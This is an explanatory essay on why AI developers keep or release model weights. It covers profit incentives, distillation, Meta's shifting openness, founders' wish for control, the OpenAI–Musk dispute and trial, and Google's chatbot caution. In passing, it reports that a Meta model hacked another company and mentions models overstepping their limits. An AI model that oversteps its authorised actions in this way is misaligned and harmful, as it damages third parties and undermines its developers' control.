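# Why AI developers keep control of powerful models for reasons other than money: pride, fear of proliferation, security and binding obligations

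## What keeping control means, and what money alone would predict

Companies that train powerful AI models have to decide who may hold a model, who may use it and who may give it orders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on computers they control and sell access to them over the internet. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models that anyone can download, and Meta has done both. Developers often give reasons other than revenue for these choices, such as safety, national security or fair access. But money matters in nearly all of these choices, so any claim about other motives needs to be compared with what a developer would do if it wanted only profit.

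### Weights, copies and use

A developer physically controls a file containing the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The hardware requirement can be large. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion of these numbers, in July 2026, and recommended at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release decisions, Commey (2026) describes such a model as one that many people can download but far fewer can use.

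Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests through a chat application or an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that releases open weights loses all of these powers, because people can copy the file and nobody can recall the copies. Releasing the weights doesn't by itself make a model fully open source, since the developer may keep the training data and training code private.

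Several arrangements lie between these. In a staged release, the developer opens a model to one group after another, today often starting with security defenders so that they can repair software before attackers get the same tool. The classic case is OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, whose largest version came out 264 days after it was announced, by Commey's count. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use a model, whether or not the public ever does. Distillation lets someone with only hosted access copy part of a model's ability by training a new model on its outputs, without needing the weights.

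The word "control" covers two decisions. A developer can keep possession, meaning that nobody else gets a copy of the weights. It can also withhold access, meaning that outsiders cannot use the model at all, or only a chosen few can. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their frontier models "locked behind closed doors". That is true of the weights, but all three companies sell use of the models. Developers usually make money by keeping possession and lose it by withholding access.

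### Who "the developer" is

A company does not have a motive in the way a person does, because the people and firms that influence it want different things. Founders may hold votes far out of proportion to their financial stake, and a founder who is already rich may care more about running the project than about making more money. Board members owe duties to shareholders or, in some AI companies, to a written mission. Investors want a return. Partners such as cloud companies want to sell computing power, and Commey points out that a cloud provider can profit whether the models on its machines are open or closed.

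Employees' equity gains value when their company sells more, but many researchers also want their peers to see their work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because publishing builds a reputation, and that this preference gives companies a reason to be open apart from altruism. The largest developers have since become much more guarded, but the conflict he described remains, since the same company may employ people who want to publish and people who want to sell subscriptions.

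When a company holds a model back, its safety staff may be afraid of misuse while its finance department has a different reason. The decision may go through because both want it. From here on, "the developer" means whoever has the deciding vote, which varies between companies and decisions.

### Why profit favours keeping the weights

Suppose the deciding vote belongs to someone who wants only profit. A leading training run cost close to $1 billion in August 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing. A competitor who gets the file can sell the same product without having paid to create it. Bostrom makes the general argument, which goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that a firm with no market power cannot collect the value of its own ideas and so has less reason to produce them.

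A forum post, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, reduces the point to one expression. Say that a closed developer spent y on training its model, that the best open model cost x to train, and that f converts training cost into value for the user. Users can have f(x) without paying the closed developer anything. What it can charge for is the difference, so its revenue is proportional to

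f(y) − f(x)

If an open model catches up with a developer's best model, the developer's revenue from that model goes to zero. A developer that publishes the weights of its best model causes this itself, because the best open model is then as capable as its own.

The market is less stark than this, because customers also pay for reliability, convenience and products built around the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the competitive pressure mainly on the model itself, which is one layer in a larger bundle of services. The pressure there is considerable. The paper repeats one programmer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, and it cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. Commey reports a July 2026 finding by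 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. This is one evaluator's result in one domain, but if it is roughly right elsewhere, a closed developer is selling a few months' head start and has a financial reason not to give it away.

Keeping a model earns nothing unless the developer sells its use, and hosted access lets it do that without releasing the weights. Hosting also gives the developer usage data and customers who depend on its service. Selling access matters more to smaller companies. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that start-ups rarely open their models because API access is their main product, whereas big companies have other services to sell.

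Some openness can be the most profitable choice, even for a developer that sells access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market with an established developer, a customer that builds an application on its model, and a rival developer that arrives later. Openness in this analysis ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. It helps the customer adapt the established developer's model, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later, because the customer can reuse published tools and configurations. Meanwhile, the customer learns the quirks of the model it already uses, which makes switching harder.

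The developer's best policy depends on how strong that learning is:

- If learning is weak, the customer will leave anyway. The developer opens fully, charges a high fee and takes the money while it lasts. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest".
- If learning is stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness, so that switching stays costly ("Defend").
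- If learning is very strong, the developer lowers its fee to get the customer using the model as much as possible, and can then afford to be fairly open again, because experience holds the customer in place ("Dominate").

In this market, where nobody fears misuse or wants glory, openness falls and then rises as learning strengthens. Pricing alone could therefore lead a company to open, close and then partly open its models over a few years, even if the changes may look like a struggle with its conscience.

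### When profit favours withholding access

Selling access usually pays, but it has costs, and for some models the costs may exceed the revenue.

The most important financial incentive to withhold a model is its value for research. A model that can do an engineer's work would be as useful to rivals as to the company that built it. AI Frontiers asks why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. In its examples, from August 2025, Google was producing over a quarter of its new code with AI and had a coding assistant for internal use only, and OpenAI had a model with gold-medal performance in mathematics that it did not plan to release for months. The incentive grows with capability. If a model can substantially speed up the building of its successor, a few months of exclusive use may be worth more than the subscription revenue from those months.

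This argument has limits. Exclusive use of a model is worth little if rivals have one that is equally good, and subscription revenue funds the next training run. Still, the argument makes it harder to infer a developer's motives from its conduct. As models get better at AI research, a developer gives up less by withholding them, so withholding them becomes weaker evidence of motives other than money.

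A developer that hosts a model can also lose money through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. The developer cannot easily tell a customer who is doing this from one who simply uses the model heavily. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. A developer that loses enough this way may prefer to offer a model only to customers it trusts, or to sell a weaker one.

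The last cost is computing power. A chip running a model for a customer cannot at the same time train the next model or serve a cheaper one. Suppose a cluster of chips would earn $1 million a day running a very large model for the few customers who can afford it, and $1.5 million a day running a smaller model for many. The developer then withholds the large model because the smaller one earns more, not out of fear, though it could also truthfully say that the large model is dangerous.

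A developer motivated only by profit would withhold a model whenever the revenue from selling access was less than the combined cost of losing some of its research lead, losses to distillation and forgoing the best other use of the chips. For most models, most of the time, the revenue is higher, which is why companies sell access. Outsiders can rarely check this in a particular case because developers do not publish the figures.

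### When profit favours giving the weights away

Some companies do better by publishing. Bostrom's explanation is that they own a complementary asset, something that becomes more valuable when the published technology spreads. For example, a mining company that invents a new way to extract ore can profit even if rivals copy it, because the method makes the company's own deposits worth more. An AI developer's complementary asset might be a social network, a cloud business or a line of devices. Commey adds that a company can use an open release more aggressively, to turn a competitor's paid product into a cheap commodity or to establish a technical standard, while third parties bear the harm from misuse.

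Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when opening makes sense for a competitor in a race. Each developer i chooses aᵢ, which is 1 for open and 0 for closed. Its position in the race is

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

where dᵢ is the position it reaches by its own efforts, δᵢ is what it gains from outsiders when it opens (bug fixes, improvements, reputation, easier recruiting), and the sum adds up what it picks up from each rival j that opens. The developer does not care about its position as such. It cares about its distance from the best rival:

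uᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ

It follows that a developer opens only if its own gain from opening is larger than the amount by which opening improves the position of the best rival. (Opening can change who the best rival is, so the comparison is between the best rival before and the best rival after.)

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule separates leaders from laggards. A leader at 100 is 10 ahead of a follower at 90. If the leader opens its model, it gains 5 and the follower gains 8, so the lead shrinks to 7. The leader therefore stays closed. A laggard at 60 is 40 behind the same leader. If the laggard opens its model, it gains 5, and the leader, who has little to learn from it, gains 1. The gap shrinks to 36, so the laggard opens.

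Mladenovic and colleagues do not estimate the gains for any real company, so their result shows the direction of position's effect but not its size. The players also maximise their lead rather than their profit. A lead is worth money, but people also want to be first for its own sake, and a race of this kind would look the same whether the players were motivated by pride or money.

Some evidence suggests that companies behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major model releases up to about the start of 2024 with the models' scores on a standard benchmark. A lead of 10 points, on a 100-point scale, over the best existing open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of a model being opened. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, which fits the complementary-asset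 explanation. These are correlations from a young industry with few developers, but they suggest that a model's quality and its owner's other businesses could have been used to predict a fair amount about its release, without considering the owner's values.

### Writing the other motives into the same sum

Commey offers a compact way to put money and concern for others on one scale. A private developer choosing a release policy would maximise

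U = π − χJ

Here π is the profit from the policy, and J is the expected harm to other people, with later harm discounted: J = ∫ e^(−ρt) H(t) dt, where H(t) is expected harm at time t and ρ is the discount rate. The developer counts a share χ (chi) of that harm as its own. At χ = 0 it ignores harm to others, and at χ = 1 it weighs a dollar of that harm the same as a dollar of lost profit. Commey introduces the formula mainly for contrast and spends most of the paper on what would be best for society, including the question of whom a restriction actually delays.

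Suppose wide access would bring $10 billion in profit and $8 billion in expected harm, while restricted access would bring $7 billion in profit and $2 billion in expected harm. Restricting access would cost the developer $3 billion in profit and prevent $6 billion in expected harm. The developer restricts access if χ, the share of the harm it counts as its own, is greater than one half (6χ > 3).

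The formula has no place for a founder who wants to be in charge, or for a court. Two more terms make room for them. They are a bookkeeping device and do not come from Commey or from any published model:

U = π − χJ + V − P

V, the value of control, is the money the decision-maker would give up to keep the right to decide, beyond any profit that right brings. P, the expected penalties, is the total of fines, damages for breach of contract, lost government business and similar losses, each multiplied by its probability.

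Each motive should be counted only once. A developer's fear of losing customers after a misuse scandal belongs in π, and its fear of a lawsuit belongs in P. χJ covers only harm that the developer would mind even if it faced no consequences itself. The extra revenue that a founder can extract by holding on to the company is profit, so V covers only what holding on is worth to the founder beyond that revenue.

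Pride and the wish to be in charge go into V. Fear of proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people the developer cannot supervise, goes into χJ. Theft of the weights would affect two terms, since it would destroy the lead that earns π and give the model to someone who may do harm with it. A model that oversteps its limits can also do damage that counts under several terms. Government pressure, contracts and statutes mostly work through P, and they sometimes favour access over restriction, because a developer that has promised a partner access incurs a penalty for refusing it.

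### Why a stated motive is weak evidence

Now compare wide access with restricted access in the extended formula. The developer restricts when

χ × (harm avoided) + (control gained) + (penalties avoided) > profit given up

If restriction costs no profit, or earns some, the inequality can hold with χ at zero, no taste for control and no expected penalties, so a developer motivated only by money would restrict too. A developer that says it restricts for safety may be sincere, but in this case its conduct does not confirm it.

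Made-up probabilities can again illustrate the point. Imagine we think there is a 50% chance that a developer cares seriously about harm, and it then keeps its weights and cites safety. A developer that cares might do that 90% of the time. One that doesn't care about harm but wants revenue might do it 80% of the time, because keeping the weights brings in money and safety is a respectable reason to give. The observation therefore raises our estimate from 50% to about 53%. If the developer instead turns away billions in sales, which a caring developer might do half the time and an uncaring one 5% of the time, our estimate rises from 50% to about 91%.

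The same caution applies when developers ask for rules. Habibi finds that a firm with a large quality lead may profit from making the open-source community less effective, because that slows the free alternatives. Habibi considers this relevant to major technology companies' calls to regulate open releases. Such a company may be right about the danger, but it also has a commercial reason to warn of it, so its warning alone cannot establish that the danger is real.

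The stated motives may still be true. People do hold convictions that happen to be profitable, and a company may have chosen its business partly to fit them. But conviction and profit would lead the company to act the same way, so its behavior alone can't show which motive is at work.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta is the most useful example because it has changed direction more than once, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has written at length about why.

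Meta launched Llama, a family of open-weight models, in February 2023. Zuckerberg's explanation at the time was commercial. He told CNBC, in remarks that Habibi quotes, that Meta wanted to build generative AI into all its products and that he did not expect much revenue from Llama in the near term. By 2024 he had added a public-spirited reason. In an essay that Fortune (2025) quotes, he wrote that open source was necessary for a good future with AI because it would spread the benefits and keep power out of the hands of a few companies.

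Zuckerberg's tone changed in July 2025. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a new essay in which he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and cited the risks of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability).

Muse Spark followed in April 2026. Meta put it into its own assistant, offered an API preview to selected partners and did not publish the weights. Fortune (2026) observed that this made the model even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta describes a model built for its products, mentions a stronger risk framework and says it hopes to open-source future versions. It does not repeat the previous summer's warning or give any other reason for keeping this model closed.

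Then, on August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights. The model, distilled from Muse, is fairly small at 30 billion parameters, and its licence permits nearly any use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In an accompanying essay of some 6,500 words, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. The trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and no mention of advertising, Meta's main business.

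Concern about concentrated power does not explain this sequence well on its own, because Zuckerberg voiced it in both 2024 and 2026, and Meta shipped its most closed model in between. Concern about risk fits 2025 and the closing of Muse Spark, though Meta did not cite it in April. It fits August 2026 less well. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. That was an odd time to promise more open weights if fear of harm was guiding Meta's decisions. But Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop, and someone worried about superintelligence could consistently publish it.

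The commercial explanation fits better, but not perfectly. In 2023 Meta had no significant business selling model access, and a free model could improve its enormous products, so it gave up little revenue by opening its models. Then it spent heavily on a new laboratory, built Muse Spark for those products and kept it closed. After its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, it returned to openness. Nolan's August 2026 report suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and stand apart from its closed rivals. This is close to what Mladenovic and colleagues would predict for a company that is behind. But if Meta was behind in April as well as in August, the same rule implies that it should have opened Muse Spark too. Perhaps Meta expected to catch up, or was defending its customer relationships in the way Xu and colleagues describe, though they mention Muse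 Spark only as an example of how openness varies and don't claim to explain it. With enough added assumptions like these, a profit motive can fit almost any sequence of decisions, which is as much a weakness of the financial explanation as a strength.

Meta's record doesn't show whether Zuckerberg is sincere about the balance of power, because Meta has never clearly given up money for the reason it stated. Its promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 comes closest, but a company that trails its rivals may lose little by releasing its weights.

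### Where to look

We can tell a developer's motives apart only when the most profitable choice differs from the one that would serve its stated motive. Keeping the weights private rarely meets this test, because it is usually also the profitable choice. Withholding access from paying customers often does, provided that the developer had the chips to serve them, had no better use for the model in its own research, and held out long enough to lose significant revenue. A two-week delay before a launch loses little. A leading developer that published its best weights for the sake of fairness would also meet the test, as would a founder who turned down a lucrative sale that would have ended his say in the company.

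A costly restriction shows that the left-hand side of the inequality is large, but not which of its terms made it so. A founder who cannot bear to share his creation, a safety team that fears a cyberattack and a lawyer with a government letter may all keep the same model locked. To tell them apart, one has to know what each would do in other circumstances. The founder, for instance, would be reluctant to hand the decision to a trusted outside body, while the safety team might welcome it. The lawyer would unlock the model as soon as the government withdrew the letter.

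## Pride, reputation and the wish to be in charge

People often blame ego when a founder refuses to share a powerful model, but the word covers several motives that lead to different conduct. Some founders value the right to decide for its own sake, even if nobody knows they have it. Some want public credit for building the model. Others mainly fear the embarrassment of putting their name to a product that makes mistakes in public.

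A founder who wants to make the decisions himself will resist handing them to a board or a regulator, but may be content to either release the model or keep it secret, as long as he chose. One who wants credit has a reason to show the model off and may not much mind who owns it. Fear of embarrassment is a reason to wait until the model works reliably, or until a competitor has been ridiculed for releasing a faulty one.

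Pride doesn't always lead developers to restrict a model, since a founder who keeps one hidden gives up praise as well as profit. Embarrassment can also lose a company customers, but avoiding that loss is a financial motive, unlike the wish not to look foolish.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

It is hard to measure how much people value the right to decide for its own sake, because that right is usually also useful. A manager who won't delegate may simply expect to do the job better. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz report a laboratory experiment they designed to exclude this practical benefit.

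Each subject playing the "principal" could either keep control of a project and decide how much costly effort to put into it, or leave those choices to another subject, the "agent". More effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up control. At exactly that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

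Each option amounts to a gamble between a high payoff and a low one. The experimenters later offered the principals the same two gambles with no decision right attached, and found the sure payment each principal would accept in place of each gamble. If principals cared only about money, the two payments would match. Most principals valued the gamble that came with giving up control more highly, by about 17% on average. If keeping control gave a principal a gamble worth $10 to her, she would keep it until the alternative was worth about $11.70.

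The laboratory offered no fame and no later benefit from control, so the result is good evidence that many people value deciding for its own sake. It doesn't reliably show how much an AI founder values it, because the sums were small and founders are unusual people who have already chosen to run something. Disagreement also seems to matter. When experimenters put teams in the same position, teams that decided smoothly valued the right to decide far less than individuals did, often at an amount indistinguishable from zero, while teams in conflict valued it very highly.

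### Founders who stay in charge of smaller companies

Start-up founders face a similar choice with real money. A new company needs skilled co-founders, experienced managers and investors, and the best of them want shares and votes in return. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured what happens to founders who refuse, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups between 2005 and 2012. A company scored one point if its founders had kept the chief executive's job and another if they had kept a majority of the board.

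Each step up this scale was associated with a valuation 17.1 to 22.0% lower at the company's latest financing round. If the discounts compound, a company whose founders kept both was worth roughly 31 to 39% less than a similar one whose founders kept neither. The pattern was stronger in companies at least three years old, where the main challenge has often shifted from building a product to running a large organisation.

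The study can't establish that founders willingly accept a less valuable company to keep control. A struggling company may fail to attract the investors who would have taken over its board, leaving its founder in control of a company worth little. Wasserman compares some companies with themselves in later years. This removes fixed differences between companies but not changes in their prospects, and he does not assume that causation runs only one way. Only 10 to 20% of the companies invited each year answered the survey.

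A founder can also end up richer by keeping control, even if the company is worth less as a result. Suppose a founder keeps control and owns half of a company worth $65 million, so his stake is worth $32.5 million. If giving up control had made the company worth $100 million but left him with a quarter of it, his stake would be worth $25 million.

Wasserman's example of Lew Cirne suggests that at least some founders do want control. Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology and gave investors three of its five board seats. They replaced him as chief executive, and his successor led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne admitted that he could not have created so much value himself, but still regretted the choices that had lost him the job. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept control of the board and the top job, even though this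 meant slower growth.

### What buyers pay for control

Share prices provide another way to measure the value of control. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, studied 412 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. The buyer of such a block pays for a share of the company's future profits and for whatever else comes with being in charge, while an ordinary shareholder pays only for the profits. The value of control is therefore the difference, after an adjustment, between the price per share of the block and the market price once the deal is public.

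Suppose a company has 100 million shares and an investor buys 40 million of them at $12 each. After the purchase is announced, the shares trade at $10, which values the company at $1 billion. The investor has paid $80 million more than the market price, so control is worth about 8% of the company's equity.

In the actual sales, control was worth 14% on average, with national averages from minus 4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. Control can have a negative value because the controller has a lot of money tied up in one company and may share in its disgrace. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* reports that the published version of the study used 393 sales and found the same average. It lists the United States among the countries where control was worth 3% or less.

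Pride may account for very little of this premium. Dyck and Zingales find it hard to explain premiums of many millions by "the pure pleasure of command". A controlling shareholder can also profit from his position, for example by having the company sell its goods cheaply to another firm he owns, or by using what he learns as its head to invest elsewhere. Premiums were lower in countries where companies paid their taxes more fully, as we would expect if buyers were paying partly for the chance to divert money. These are correlations between countries, but they suggest that the average buyer pays much less than the full premium for the feeling of being in charge.

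It isn't an upper limit for every founder, because one who would refuse any offer never sells a block and so never enters the data. James An of Stanford Law School argues in *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that some of what a controlling founder enjoys may also be impossible to buy in any other way. A company can give a hired chief executive a jet, a large salary and even some fame, but only control can make him safe from dismissal or give him the standing of the known controller of a celebrated technology company. Being chief executive did not protect Altman in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him, though he returned a few days later.

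An also warns against treating the appetite for control as a fixed feature of an industry. Many large publishers, broadcasters and film studios had no controlling shareholder before the 1980s, though most Americans now take it for granted that very rich individuals control media companies. Law and economic conditions changed how much control was worth. The same could happen in AI, where founders may be dominant now as much because investors are willing to accept it as because of the founders' characters.

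### Why AI founders are a harder case

These figures can't be scaled up to estimate what a founder would give up to stay in charge of an AI company. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of the trial described below, so 3% would be about $26 billion and 17% about $145 billion. But the American share premium includes opportunities to make money, and the laboratory figure is a fraction of a small gamble by someone who could not lose a fortune. Nobody knows whether a person who values making the decision in a $10 gamble at $1.70 would value it proportionally when billions are at stake.

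The founders of AI companies also tend to believe that the technology could determine who holds power, and that some of their rivals would use it badly. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival would misuse a very powerful model and a 5% chance that he would do so himself. By his own estimates, staying in charge reduces expected harm, as discussed in the last section, so he has a reason to do it whether or not he enjoys it.

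The measurements above don't cover this motive, because the laboratory principals did not think of their agents as dangerous and the buyers of share blocks were not trying to save anyone. An AI founder may sincerely believe that he would use the power better than a rival, even though the belief is also convenient for him. If two rivals each believe this, at least one of them is wrong, but both will feel that they are right.

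### The OpenAI emails of 2017

The most detailed record of such a dispute comes from OpenAI's founders. Much of it became public because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued the company, and OpenAI published more in response. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects the messages, starting with one from May 2015, before the company existed. In it, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. From the beginning, concern about who would build AI was part of OpenAI's reason for developing it.

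According to a timeline from OpenAI (2024), the founders of OpenAI, then a non-profit, had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. That summer they agreed with Musk that they needed a for-profit company, and by autumn they were arguing about who would run it. OpenAI says Musk asked for a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* quotes his proposal for a board structure in which he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company".

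On 20 September 2017, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sent an email that questioned the motives of both men. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces part of what they wrote to Musk. He had told them that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated being a chief executive and would much rather not be one. Being seen to be in charge apparently mattered to him apart from the work. (He may also have thought that a company needs one visible leader. The account of his reasons comes from people who were negotiating against him.)

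Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work). Brockman and Sutskever's main objection was that the proposed structure would still let him keep control later, whatever he intended at the time. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their fear of "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

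Musk had answered that their power lay in their freedom to leave. In an ordinary start-up, a threat to leave is serious because the company is worth little without its best researchers. They replied that once OpenAI was really on the way to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual in it, so a threat to resign would restrain nobody. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but argued that it made no sense to respond with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

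Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Brockman and Sutskever also questioned Altman's motives. They told him they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. ABC News describes doubts about why he wanted to be chief executive. The people who worked most closely with Musk and Altman could not tell whether they wanted power for its own sake or for the mission, so outsiders should be cautious about judging their motives.

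Musk wanted either full control of OpenAI or a merger with his car company, Tesla. He got neither and eventually left. OpenAI says that he withheld funding during the talks, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. The founders who stayed said they refused Musk's terms because no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI. They risked losing their main donor's money, which is some evidence that they meant it. But refusing also let them keep control of the company, so it doesn't show whether they objected to one-man rule on principle or only to being ruled by Musk. They also didn't make decisions smoothly, and if the laboratory results carry over, the quarrel may have made everyone value control more.

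### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's lawsuit reached a federal jury in Oakland on 27 April 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had used his $38 million of early support for a charitable project and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI. Each side accused the other of wanting money or power and claimed to be protecting OpenAI's original purpose.

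OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* prints private notes from 2017 that Musk's lawyers had quoted in part. The notes were written before the lawsuit, so they weren't meant to persuade a jury. They record that after a breakfast together, Brockman and Sutskever truly wanted the "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and also wanted to get back to work. OpenAI adds in its commentary that the two would have stayed with the non-profit if it could have raised enough money. It also says that in early October, after the talks collapsed, Musk's go-between Shivon Zilis told them that he wanted two more board seats as part of their commitment to the non-profit. If this is accurate, Musk sought more control under either legal form, and control mattered more to him than whether OpenAI was a charity or a business. However, OpenAI chose and annotated these documents to win a lawsuit,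 so its interpretation calls for the same caution as any litigant's.

Musk sought more than $100 billion in damages, but the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the money would have gone to OpenAI's non-profit arm, not to him. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman. These requests suggest that he wasn't seeking a payout. He might have made them because of a grievance, but also because he owned a rival AI company. Losing its leaders and transferring so much money would have thrown OpenAI into disorder shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public.

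On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. The jurors took less than two hours to reject that, and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he plans to appeal. The verdict settled whether Musk had sued in time and did not address why either side acted. Musk was right that the court had not ruled on the merits, and OpenAI's lawyer was wrong to call the verdict confirmation that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

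### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis, whom the OpenAI founders feared, was meanwhile trying to limit Google's control over DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those used by non-profits. They thought a single company should not control a technology as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

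Money is a poor explanation for why DeepMind sought independence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the laboratory's large losses, and independence would have put that support at risk. The founders evidently wanted something that Alphabet was not giving them. It is harder to say whether they wanted to be in charge themselves or to keep the technology away from any one company, because the same legal structure would have served both aims.

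The outcome fits Wasserman's account of founders who need other people's resources. DeepMind's founders had taken Google's money and computers, which also gave them an owner who could refuse them legal control. Hassabis lost that argument, but the merger then put him in charge of a larger laboratory with more researchers and computing power. Someone who cares about shaping a technology might accept that exchange, even though he would have preferred to have both.

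### Google's chatbots and the fear of embarrassment

Google sells access to its best models today, but for several years it held back its chatbots. It described a conversational model called Meena in January 2020 and announced a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021. The public could not use either, apart from a small trial of LaMDA in 2022. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, had explained the caution at a staff meeting. They said Google had more reputation to lose than a small start-up if its chatbot made things up.

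Other companies' failures had given Google reason to worry about its reputation. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users got it to post racist messages. In November 2022, Meta took down a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days, when researchers ridiculed the falsehoods it produced. But Google also had a commercial reason to wait. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might give people less reason to click on them. Google's concern for its reputation was probably sincere, but it was also a more comfortable explanation to give than the commercial one.

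ChatGPT changed both calculations. People used it in enormous numbers despite its obvious mistakes, which suggested that the public would forgive errors in something that looked like an experiment. Google now also risked the embarrassment of having invented much of the technology and fallen behind in using it. The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard.

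Much as Google had feared, an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public the following month, because staying out of the market had become a greater risk than further damage to its reputation. Fear of embarrassment restrains a developer only while its competitors also hold back, so one bold release can lead a whole industry to abandon its caution.

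### Credit needs an audience

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind LaMDA, wanted Google to release its chatbots much earlier than it did. After failing to persuade the company, they left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in 2022. A start-up also offered them equity, so recognition may not have been their only motive. But their departure extends Bostrom's observation about researchers who prefer employers that let them publish. People who have built something remarkable want others to see it, and a company that doesn't release it may lose them.

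Developers can get credit without giving a model away, though. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, which most of today's language models use, and became famous in the field. Google later released the weights of some models built on this design, such as BERT in 2018, but withheld those of others, including LaMDA. A developer can win admiration with a paper, a test score or a demonstration, and far more by selling access to millions of people, without giving anyone the weights. The wish for credit therefore mainly discourages developers from keeping a model for secret internal use, and hardly discourages them from keeping the weights to themselves.

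Someone who wants credit also has a reason to hurry. The first company to show a new ability gets most of the attention, so a company that waits six months for more safety tests may lose its researchers the credit for years of work. It can reduce this risk by announcing the model at once and releasing it later. The early announcement attracts attention and may even add to the excitement, since a model too powerful to release sounds more impressive than one anybody can try. Modesty or fear may therefore not be the company's only motive for such an announcement.

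### Is the wish for control only a wish for money later?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that founders want control because it will eventually make them richer. Dyck and Zingales show that control often brings money that other shareholders don't receive. A founder who controls the board can also refuse a low takeover offer and wait for a better one. Even Musk's demands in 2017 were partly ordinary. Wasserman explains that investors routinely ask for votes and board seats to protect their money from founders with other aims, and Musk was being asked to fund an organisation that would need billions. It was not unusual for him to want a large say in how it spent the money, although absolute control went well beyond what investors usually get.

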